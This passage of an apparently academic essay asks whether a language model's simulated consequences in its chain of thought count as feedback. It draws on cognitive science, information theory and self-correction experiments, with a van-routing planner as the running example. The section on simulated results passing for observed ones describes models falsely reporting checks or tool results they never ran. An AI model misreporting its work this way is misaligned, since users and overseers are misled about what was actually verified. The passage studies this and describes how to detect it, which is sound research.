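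One of Grush's examples is Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel built with a three-jointed arm and a camera connected to a grid of 64 by 64 units. Murphy has to reach an object without hitting obstacles. At first it moves the real arm by trial and error, while the grid learns how each command changes the picture. After enough practice, Murphy can disconnect the arm and camera and send its commands to the grid alone, so that only the image of the arm moves. If the imagined arm hits an obstacle, Murphy backs up and tries another path. Once it finds a path that works, it reconnects the arm and carries out the whole movement in one go.

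The van's planner does something similar when it rejects the route A-B-C and tries A-C-B, but its driving times came from a prompt, whereas Murphy learned from its own movements.

*The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) argues that thinking, or at least much of it, is simulated interaction with the environment. The theory assumes that the brain can begin an action and suppress it before any muscle moves, and that it can activate its sensory areas from within, much as it does when perceiving. It also assumes that an action, even a suppressed one, can trigger the sensory activity that would normally follow it. This activity then acts as a stimulus for the next suppressed action. A long chain can develop this way, allowing an animal to test a course of action before taking it.

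Hesslow's account of simulation doesn't use internal models. It relies on learned associations in the same parts of the brain that act and perceive. A reasoning model is similar in one respect, because the same network writes the plan and predicts its results, and each line it writes affects the next.

Evidence suggests that imagined perceptions can have some of the effects of real ones. Hesslow cites a study in which people imagined exercising their legs, and their heart rate and breathing rose in proportion to the imagined effort. In an experiment by Finke, people pointed at a target while wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. People normally miss at first and then adapt, and Finke found that imagining the errors was enough for them to adapt. But someone who imagined missing on the wrong side would presumably adapt in the wrong direction.

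These theories make a good case that a prediction can play the same role within the system as a sensed result, though the two are not equivalent in every way. Grush compares an emulator to a flight simulator, which turns a pilot's movements into instrument readings. A falling altimeter reading in a simulator makes the pilot pull up, just as it would in a real aircraft, but it gives no information about the height of any aircraft.

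### A thousand imagined trips

Information theory lets us state this limit exactly. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. The data-processing inequality says that for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

No calculation on $X$ can increase the information $X$ carries about $Y$. For example, if a photograph contains nothing that distinguishes one number plate from another, sharpening it will not reveal the plate number.

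In a text-only run, let $B$ be the state of the bridge, $X$ the prompt, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $R$ the random draws that pick each token. Everything the model writes, $T$, is a function of $X$, $\theta$ and $R$. The random draws have nothing to do with the bridge, the prompt or the parameters, so

$$I(T;B) \le I(X,\theta,R;B) = I(X,\theta;B)$$

However long the chain of thought becomes, it contains no more information about the bridge than the prompt and the parameters did at the start. The parameters may well contain some, for instance if the training text described how often high winds shut such bridges, and the model can make this explicit in its reasoning.

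Suppose the model's only information about the bridge is the 10% chance of closure given in the prompt. It simulates a thousand trips, with a 10% chance of the bridge being shut on each. It should get about 100 closures, give or take 10 or so, and suppose it gets 112. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should stay at exactly 10% rather than rise to 11.2%, because the simulation is just as likely to produce 112 closures when the real bridge is open as when it is shut.

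Now suppose the model instead receives one report from a traffic service that is right 95% of the time, whether the bridge is open or shut. The report says that it is shut. Over a thousand days, we would expect the bridge to be shut on 100, and the service to report this correctly on 95 of them. On the other 900 days, it would wrongly report a closure 45 times. The probability that the bridge is shut is therefore

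$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{95}{140} \approx 68\%$$

This lowers the expected score for A-C-B from 1.8 to about 0.64, still counting one point per parcel delivered on time, while A-B-C still scores 1. A single report is therefore enough to change the recommended route, whereas a thousand simulated trips give no reason to change it. If the service had reported that the bridge was open, the probability of a closure would have fallen to about 0.6%.

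The model may also treat its simulations as evidence. Two independent reports of a closure from services this reliable would raise the probability that the bridge is shut to about 98%. If the model wrote two such reports while exploring possibilities and later treated them as real, it would assign the closure that same probability without any new information about the bridge.

### Information the planner could not yet use

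The information argument may seem too strong. The prompt already determined when the van would reach C by A-B-C, so the inequality also implies that writing "17:10" added no information about whether the van would be late. Yet the model was much more likely to answer correctly after writing that line.

Shannon's information theory places no limit on how much computing an observer can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal those plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from the messages.

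Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer can use. Each method $f$ takes some input $x$ and gives a probability to each possible outcome $y$. They first define the lowest average surprise that the observer can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $\inf$ picks out the best available method, and $-\log f[x](y)$ is large when the method gave a low probability to what actually happened. The usable information is the amount by which the input reduces this surprise:

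$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the observer receives no input. Calculation can increase usable information when $\mathcal{V}$ leaves out some possible methods. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, which calculation cannot increase.

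In the van example, suppose the obvious order misses a closing time in exactly half of a large collection of delivery prompts. The observer can compare two clock times written side by side but can't add. It can only guess from the prompt alone, so the usable information about lateness is 0 bits. Once someone writes the arrival time beside the closing time, the observer gets every case right and the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases.

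No calculation produces a similar gain for the bridge. Xu and colleagues show that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the usable information is zero whatever methods the observer has. If the prompt gives 10% every day, the simulated trips are independent of whether the bridge is shut on a particular day, so nobody can use them to predict it. The table compares the cases, assuming that the observer also knows how reliable the traffic service is.

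| Text the observer reads | Question | Shannon information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Is the obvious order late? | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The prompt and the calculated arrival time | Is the obvious order late? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The prompt and a thousand simulated trips | Is the bridge shut today? | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The prompt and one traffic report | Is the bridge shut today? | 0.3 bits | 0.3 bits |

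Something similar may happen in people. In an experiment Hesslow describes, people predicted how far they could tilt a glass of water before it spilled, and they did better when they imagined tilting it. They had observed nothing new, so imagining the movement presumably helped them use knowledge they already had.

Calculation can also make predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which is negative when an observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input. Suppose the planner makes an addition error and writes that A-B-C reaches C at 16:50. An observer who trusts this line might lower the probability of lateness from 50% to 5%. Since the van is late, the observer's surprise rises from 1 bit to about 4.3, so the line provides about −3.3 bits of usable information.

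Whether the chain of thought creates usable information also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The network can do only limited computation per token, so a sum it has already written can help it predict what comes next. But if we treat the whole run as the observer, it can write out sums itself, so the information in the prompt was usable from the start.

Usable information explains how the planner can learn from its own arithmetic, and why a computation can be worth the resources it uses. It doesn't show that the arithmetic is feedback. An army may learn a lot by decrypting a message, but we would call the message feedback only if it concerned the effects of something the army had done. The 17:10 figure is closer to feedback because it depends on the planner's draft, but it describes an effect the draft would have only if somebody drove it.

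### Mistakes that simulation can expose

A plan can go wrong because it conflicts with information the planner already has (a consistency error) or because that information doesn't match the world (a world error). The first draft contained a consistency error, because the driving and closing times in the prompt ruled out the route A-B-C, and simulating the route was enough to expose the error.

Suppose instead that the drive from A to C now takes 85 minutes instead of 70 because of roadworks, and nobody has updated the prompt. On the planner's second route, the van will reach C at 17:05, after closing time. But each time the planner checks the route, it will use 70 minutes and get 16:50. More careful arithmetic won't reveal the error, because the plan and the check rely on the same false figure.

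Simulation can sometimes reveal a world error. If the prompt also gives the distance from A to C as 10 kilometres, the planner can calculate that the van would average less than 9 kilometres an hour. That speed is a reason to doubt the figures, and if they contradicted each other outright, at least one would have to be false. But the planner can't determine from this calculation whether the distance or the time is wrong, or whether the traffic is very heavy. If all the false figures agree with one another, the planner will find no conflict.

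Errors in a prediction can also accumulate when nothing corrects them, and a text-only run has no sensory signals that could do so. Grush discusses an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan in which people moved a hand they couldn't see and then estimated its position. They tended to overestimate how far it had gone, and the error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to about a second, then shrank for longer movements. The researchers argued that people rely on prediction at first, so their errors build up until signals from the arm arrive and correct them.

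If the planner finds no further problem with A-C-B, this doesn't confirm that the route works on the road. Phantom limbs are a similar case. Some people who have lost a limb still feel it and can move this phantom at will, while others feel it but can't move it. Grush notes that those who can't move it have often had a period of paralysis before the amputation. A possible explanation is that the paralysed limb kept sending signals that it had not moved, so the emulator learned to predict no movement. Without such a period, the emulator never receives those signals, so it goes on predicting movement even after the limb is gone.

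Chai and Railton regard every action as partly an experiment, because its outcome can differ from what the agent expected and so challenge the agent's model of the world. A simulated outcome can't challenge the model that generates it, although it can conflict with the agent's other beliefs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts how brains and language models learn to predict. Brains develop their predictions while controlling behaviour, and the consequences keep correcting them. Language models learn first from records of what people wrote and did, which can leave them able to describe a plan fluently but poor at judging whether it is feasible in a particular setting. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate their simulations are.

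### Chess, mathematics and deliveries

In chess, a prediction can be as good as an observation. Suppose a player works out that a queen move would leave the opponent with no legal move and not in check. Under the rules, this is stalemate and the game is a draw. The player doesn't have to make the move to find out, because the rules determine the result and no unforeseen event can change it.

This works because the rules are exact and the player knows the rules and the position. The player can still make a consistency error, such as forgetting that a bishop blocks a line, but a more careful check can expose it. The rules don't determine which legal move the opponent will choose. A player can deal with this by checking every possible reply, as when proving that checkmate follows in two moves. But a prediction that the opponent will greedily take a pawn depends on the person, so it can be wrong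 however well the player calculates.

Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and describe what it received from these games as feedback. The games took place inside a computer, but a win was still a real win under the rules of chess. The information argument still applies, because the rules already implied which moves were good. Playing the games made some of this information usable.

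In mathematics, it is even harder to separate a simulated consequence from an actual one. Suppose a model guesses that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards. It tries values in order and gets a prime every time until it reaches 40:

$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 \times 41$$

When a model tests a guessed formula by working out a sum and the formula fails, the calculation alone shows that the guess is false. The sum is an actual case of the formula failing, not an imitation of one, so it is misleading to call the result a simulated consequence.

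The van's delivery round contains a problem of this kind. If an examiner asks which order satisfies the figures in the prompt, 17:10 is the exact arrival time for A-B-C and nothing that happens on the road could make it wrong, but if a driver asks the same question, 17:10 is only a forecast. The planner may write identical text in both cases, so we can't tell from the text alone whether it has found an actual consequence.

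Many tasks fall between chess and deliveries. A model can trace a short computer program by hand and get exactly the output a computer would produce. But if the program reads a file the model hasn't seen, the output depends on something outside the rules. Robots can learn by trial and error in detailed simulators that follow the laws of physics. Chai and Railton note, however, that these simulators capture only some elements of the world, and that transferring the skills to real machines remains a significant challenge. For example, a robot that has learned to grip a simulated cup perfectly might drop a real one because it is wet.

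### Perception also uses a model

One might object that people do not observe the world directly either. A drawing of a wire cube is twelve flat lines, but we see a solid object, and we can sometimes switch which face appears to be in front. Grush argues that the brain always maintains an estimate of its surroundings, which the senses only constrain. He calls perception "a controlled hallucination process". If sensed feedback is already largely prediction, it may seem arbitrary not to count a signal that is entirely prediction as feedback.

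But feedback from the world can correct only one of the two. In the Kalman filter, even a small gain lets measurements influence the estimate. Suppose the planner expects the drive from A to C to take 70 minutes, but it takes 85, and the driver reports the correct time every day. With a gain of 0.1, each report removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 30 reports the error has shrunk from 15 minutes to about 0.6. With a gain of 0, the error stays at 15 minutes no matter how many reports arrive.

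A prediction differs from sensor feedback even when the prediction is more accurate. Predictions can be more accurate than noisy measurements, which is why a Kalman filter gives them more weight when noise is high. Similarly, a ship's navigators may do better to trust their charted position than a compass bearing taken in a storm. But if an unexpected current has moved the ship, only the bearing will tend to reflect it.

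A sensor can be so unreliable that it is no better than a simulation. If the traffic service were right only half the time, its report would leave the probability of a closure at 10%, just as the simulated trips do. A sensor therefore provides feedback only if its signal depends on the state of the world.

### Which definitions admit simulated consequences

Whether the 17:10 figure is feedback depends on which definition we use:

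| Definition of feedback | Does the 17:10 figure count? |
|---|---|
| A signal from the sensors of the controlled process | No, because the van hasn't moved |
| A discrepancy between what a system expected and what it observed (Chai and Railton) | No, because the planner observed no arrival |
| A real or predicted signal that a controller uses to adjust its commands (Grush's wider use) | Yes |
| Two systems that each influence the other (Åström and Murray) | Yes for the network and its transcript, no for the whole run and the roads |

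The earlier working definition requires input that depends on the effects of the system's own output. Whether it is met also depends on where the system's boundary lies, because the 17:10 figure is input to the network but not to the whole run.

However, the same is then true of every other token the network has written, even when it is reciting a nursery rhyme. A definition that counts the figure as feedback but not the rhyme has to be narrower. It could require, for example, that the text predict the result of a possible action and that the system revise its choice in response. Grush's emulator feedback comes close to this.

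It is reasonable to use "feedback" in this narrower sense, as long as we don't assume that the planner also has the benefits of sensed feedback. The planner did correct its route using predicted feedback, but that doesn't mean it would have detected the roadworks.

Whether the planner is an agent also doesn't depend on whether we call its predictions feedback. Franklin and Graesser require an agent's actions to affect what it senses later, and a planner that only predicts an arrival hasn't sensed it. Davoody Beni treats modelling the outcomes of one's actions as the essence of agency, which requires only the prediction.

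## What experiments show about revising without outside feedback

The van's planner corrected its route because it added up the times accurately and then used the total. A real model can fail at either step. It may approve a bad plan after checking it, or replace a good plan with a worse one. If simulated consequences can replace feedback, revision should correct more answers than it spoils. We can test this without settling what "feedback" means. The usual method is to have a model answer a question, ask it to reconsider without giving it new information, and grade both answers.

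### Early models often made their answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about a percentage point on the maths, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request to review the answer pushed the model towards choosing a different one.

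Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar revision procedures. Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With this stopping rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The rule prevents a model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, it also lets the model rule out its last choice whenever the process continues, which would help even someone who was guessing.

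Improvements that come from producing more answers or from better instructions can also look like self-correction. When copies of a model criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. In one writing task, the request to revise included requirements that were missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues added them to the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

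In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) let GPT-4 propose a solution, check it and try again for up to 15 rounds. They used puzzles that an ordinary program can check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given way, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar words disguised. The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 problems of each kind.

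| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks its own answers | A program points out the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, with a program to recognise a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made GPT-4's results worse on three of the four puzzles, largely because GPT-4 was bad at judging its own answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. The self-checking process therefore discarded good solutions and ran out of rounds on worse ones. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans.

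In the last column, GPT-4 got no information about what was wrong with its earlier attempts, yet it did about as well on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld as when a program pointed out the error. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. The Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well. GPT-4 reached 60% when a program reported only that an answer was wrong and 87% when it named the first failed move, so the description of the error seems to have helped.

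The program that checks Game of 24 answers only does arithmetic on an expression GPT-4 has already written. It adds no new facts, so a model that calculated as reliably in its own text would not need it. These results therefore do not show that models need feedback from the world. GPT-4's simulated consequences were often too inaccurate to replace feedback, even on problems where the prompt contained all the relevant information.

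### Second thoughts inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models revise as they go, so asking them to reconsider afterwards misses much of their revision. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the chain of thought itself. The researchers collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and used another language model to find each place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. They called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

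More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. We would expect the opposite if they were checking where they were most likely to be wrong.

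However, this method counts only revisions made after a model has proposed an answer. Suppose the planner writes that the best order is A-B-C, then works out the 17:10 arrival and changes its answer. Kang and colleagues would count that as a correction. If the planner works out the arrival before it proposes any order as its answer, the study treats the discovery as part of the initial reasoning and doesn't count it. The results therefore show that models rarely overturn an answer they have already given, but not how often simulated consequences shape their first answer.

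Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on chains of thought that contained different amounts of reflection. Raising the number of candidate answers in each training example from one to six increased accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers rather than from revision.

*FoE* ("Forest of Errors", 2026) similarly finds that reflection corrects very few of the errors in reasoning models' text. Reflections also become rarer, less complete and shallower in solutions after the first. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million chains of thought for sudden changes of strategy, which some researchers had taken for moments of insight. The changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy.

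A model, like a person, may change strategy mostly when it is already struggling, so a low success rate after a change doesn't mean that changing was a mistake. To test whether changing helps, researchers have to trigger the change themselves. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this at points where the model was very uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. So reconsidering can help, but the models did not reliably do it at the right times on their own.

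### The same mistake under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a striking case of models failing to use an ability they had. Tsui planted a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. The words of the mistake were identical in both conditions. The measure compares how often the model reached the right answer:

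$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{mistake in its own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same mistake in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models corrected the same errors when a user made them.

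Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, about as good as its 84.3% with reasoning on. "Wait" doesn't identify the mistake or the fix, so the model must have supplied the correction itself. This is some of the best evidence that a model's own text can correct its mistakes as feedback would.

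Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to the training examples used for ordinary chat models, which contain almost no second thoughts. Training one such model further on 5,306 examples that did contain them reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The result also bears on where the system ends and its environment begins. We can describe the transcript as the network's environment, but the ordinary models responded much better to a mistake in it when the mistake was labeled as the user's. This difference mostly disappears in reasoning models.

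The 64.5% figure comes from planted mistakes, so it does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Every test case also contained a mistake, so "Wait" was always good advice. A planner prompted to reconsider after each correct sum might abandon a good route.

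### Counting repairs and damage

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured that risk in 29 models whose parameters are public. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,r - a\,h$$

The same ability to revise can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on how good its first answers were. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17.4% of GSM8K problems right at first. Revision repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by about 25.5 percentage points. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would gain 3.5 points from repairs and lose 17.2 from damage, for a net loss of nearly 14. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if less than about 65% of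 the first answers are right.

Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. But these totals mix different procedures, and Zhang shows how much the procedure can affect the results. One model's accuracy on GSM8K did not change because its procedure kept the original answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change. Another model hit the length limit before finishing about half of its first attempts, so its score partly reflects that limit.

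Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer alone whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers predicted to benefit raised it to 86.0%. The method failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where it left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

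The clearest gains from revising come from problems that a model can check line by line. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAT, in which the solver must set several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but anyone can check one by going through the conditions. The table compares four models' results on SAT and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

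| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |

When DeepSeek revised its answers to SAT problems, it seems to have checked them rather than simply solved the problems again. It repaired 14.5% of the answers and spoiled 0.4%. If it had solved each problem again from scratch, with the same 78.6% chance of success on every one, it would have repaired about 17% and spoiled another 17%. Some problems are easier than others, which would reduce both expected figures, but it is hard to explain why DeepSeek repaired so many more answers than it spoiled unless it was keeping first answers that passed its check.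 Stav and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing revision with an equal number of fresh attempts.

The planner's check against closing times is a problem of this kind, since each condition is in the prompt and can be checked with one comparison. Revision does worse when the task has no clear test for whether an answer passes. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell.

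### People given the same second chance

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five language models the same chance to revise their answers without new information. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four models stayed level or got slightly worse. When the task was to guess the score, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review, people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's error rose.

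Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because they had no outside information. Without it, they say, a model that reads its own earlier answer can't become less uncertain about the right one, so what looks like reflection is only generating an answer again. But people had no outside information either, and they improved on two tasks where the models mostly did not. The models that solved SAT problems also improved without it. The data-processing inequality allows this, because a thinker can get more use out of information it already has.

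Part of the difference between people and models may come from their first answers. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long chain of thought before its first answer, so it may have already done the checking that people did on their second pass. On the film reviews, people began with larger errors than any of the models, so they had more room to improve. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the three best people and the best model both began with an error of about 1.6, and the people's error fell to 1.2 while the model's rose to 2.1.

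### Problems that more thought does not reach

A revision may fail because the model makes a mistake despite having the knowledge it needs, or because it lacks that knowledge. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these causes in eight fairly small reasoning models, using competition maths and difficult science questions. They interrupted a chain of thought and had the model continue from that point eight times. They treated the solution as within the model's reach if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer, and treated the model as lacking knowledge if none did.

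The researchers first studied about 13,400 places where a model had written a word like "wait" or "hmm". For each place, they compared what happened when the model continued after the word and when it continued from the same point with all such words forbidden. Because both continuations started from the same state on the same problem, a tendency to write "wait" on harder problems could not distort the result. Reconsidering helped mainly when the model was undecided and the right answer was already within reach. Small models wrote these words often but gained less from them than larger models did.

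Lee and colleagues took chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer and inserted one of three things partway through: a reminder to double-check, a stronger model's hint that did not give away the answer, or a hint for a different problem. When the model had seemed to lack knowledge, the relevant hint helped far more than the reminder, and the irrelevant hint helped very little.

This is roughly what we would expect from the difference between consistency errors and world errors. A model can find a consistency error by itself because it already has both conflicting pieces. But the categories don't match exactly, because a hint may supply a textbook fact or a useful way to set up the problem, and neither is an observation of what an action did. Eight tries are also too few to reliably distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that needs more tries. If a model has a 5% chance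 of reaching the answer from some point on each try, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$).

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model to request help from stronger models. The stronger models received only its question, not the original problem, so the small model had to identify what it was missing. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%.

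### Thinking longer or looking more often

A system that can use tools has to decide when to stop thinking and gather new information. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on systems that operate websites, points out that a longer chain of thought before each step brings in nothing new from the site. The paper therefore trains these systems to take more steps, so that they can explore, go back and change their plans, and presents this as an addition to longer thinking.

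Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied what happens when a system relies on its own predictions although it could check them. They gave 19 models real software faults to fix and recorded about 4,000 attempts. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for how much the model reasoned instead of interacting with its environment. An attempt scored high if the model planned at length and did little, sent several commands at once without waiting for the results, or stopped because it predicted the outcome. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and other models 2.2, and within each group the models with higher scores fixed fewer faults.

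A correlation like this could arise because a model that can't make progress falls back on planning. Cuadron and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from OpenAI's o1. On its low-effort setting, o1 fixed 21.0% of the faults. When it made two attempts at each fault and they kept the one with the lower score, it fixed 27.3%. Both attempts were at the same fault, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gain. But a model may still have less reason to speculate when an attempt is going well.

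On its high-effort setting, which uses more reasoning tokens, o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults and had a slightly lower overthinking score than on its low-effort setting. The amount of thinking was therefore not the problem. The score rises only when thinking replaces observing, so a model can think at length about what it has just observed without raising it.

We also need to know what a tool provides before we conclude anything from a model's failure without it. Suppose the planner has to put eight stops in order. The 40,320 possible orders are far too many to write out and check in a chain of thought, but a short program can check them all in a moment. If the planner fails alone and succeeds with the program, it lacked computing power or room to write rather than feedback from the road, because the program's result follows from figures already in the prompt. A traffic service is different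 because it provides information that no amount of computing could replace.

When a model fixes software, running a test saves it some calculation and may also give it information about files it has never opened. The benefits that Cuadron and colleagues associate with interaction could come from either.

### Predicting what an action will do

How often a model needs to check its environment depends on how well it predicts the effects of its actions. Stechly and colleagues provide an early measurement of this ability, because checking a Blocksworld plan requires working out the state of the blocks after each move. GPT-4 approved about 19% of the faulty plans it saw and rejected about 15% of the sound ones. A common mistake was misjudging whether the conditions for a move held at that point.

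In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as Blocksworld but uses different words, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 sound plans. Its overall accuracy was still 79.6% because most of the plans were faulty, and rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. Comparing the two versions remains a good test for them, since renaming the moves should not affect the accuracy of a model that really follows their consequences.

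Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $0.95^n$. That is 77% for five steps and 36% for twenty. A system that observes the result after every step can correct its errors before they build up.

This is one reason a model might do well at checking SAT answers and badly at checking plans. Each condition in a SAT problem can be checked separately, so a mistake in one check does not affect the next. In a plan, a wrong belief about the third move can spoil the predictions for all later moves. The delivery round has only three stops, which makes it easy to simulate.

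### When a simulated result passes for an observed one

A model that expects a command to work can carry on as if it had worked. Some of the systems Cuadron and colleagues studied did this, sending a series of commands that each depended on the success of the one before. A model can also report an assumed result as something it observed. In a text-only run, the planner might write, "I checked the traffic service and the bridge is open", which reads exactly like a real observation even though the planner has no service to check.

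Models can even misreport the problem they are given. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticise proposed graph colourings, it often referred to points as connected when they were not.

In a text-only run, any claim to have run a program or looked something up during the run is false, so it is easy to detect. Detecting false claims in a tool loop takes more care. The software records each command and its result, so an evaluator can match every reported check to an entry. The entry must come before the report and contain what the report says it does. A planner that queries the service about the wrong bridge, or reports the answer before it arrives, has not observed what it claims.

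A better test of whether a planner's reports come from the bridge than checking their accuracy is to keep the prompt the same and change the state of the bridge. If the reports stay the same too, they do not come from the bridge. Accuracy can hide this because the bridge is open on about 90 days out of 100. A planner that invents a report of an open bridge every day will be right on about 90 of those days, and the traffic service, at 95% reliability, will be right on about 95. The difference is clearer on the ten days when the bridge is shut, when the service will usually report nine or ten of the closures and the planner will report none.

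A reported check may mislead even when its answer is right. Suppose the planner reports running a program that found the van reaches C at 16:50. The time is correct, but the planner actually added it up in its own text. A driver who trusts programs more than a model's arithmetic will be more confident than the evidence warrants, and may not add up the three numbers to check.

The same confusion can affect judgements about agency. Someone who reads in a transcript that the planner tried a route, saw it fail and chose another might conclude that the planner acts and receives feedback, but only the record of commands and results can show whether it did. The planner could avoid the confusion by writing "if the bridge is open, the van reaches C at 16:50". The simulation would be just as useful, and the driver would know that somebody still has to check the bridge.

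## Whether feedback received in training counts

A text-only run receives no feedback from outside, but developers used a lot of feedback to train the model. Suppose an engineer spends a winter adjusting a boiler's timer according to how warm the house gets. By spring the timer works well because of that feedback, but it still runs open-loop, so it can't compensate when somebody opens a window.

The van's planner can't learn from its training whether the bridge is open today. But training may still affect whether the planner's outputs are actions, because some philosophers think a system acts only if it has learned to do what it does.

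### Learning to peck and learning to play

Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that it requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks this account into three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its environment, the system must learn to produce a certain kind of output when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

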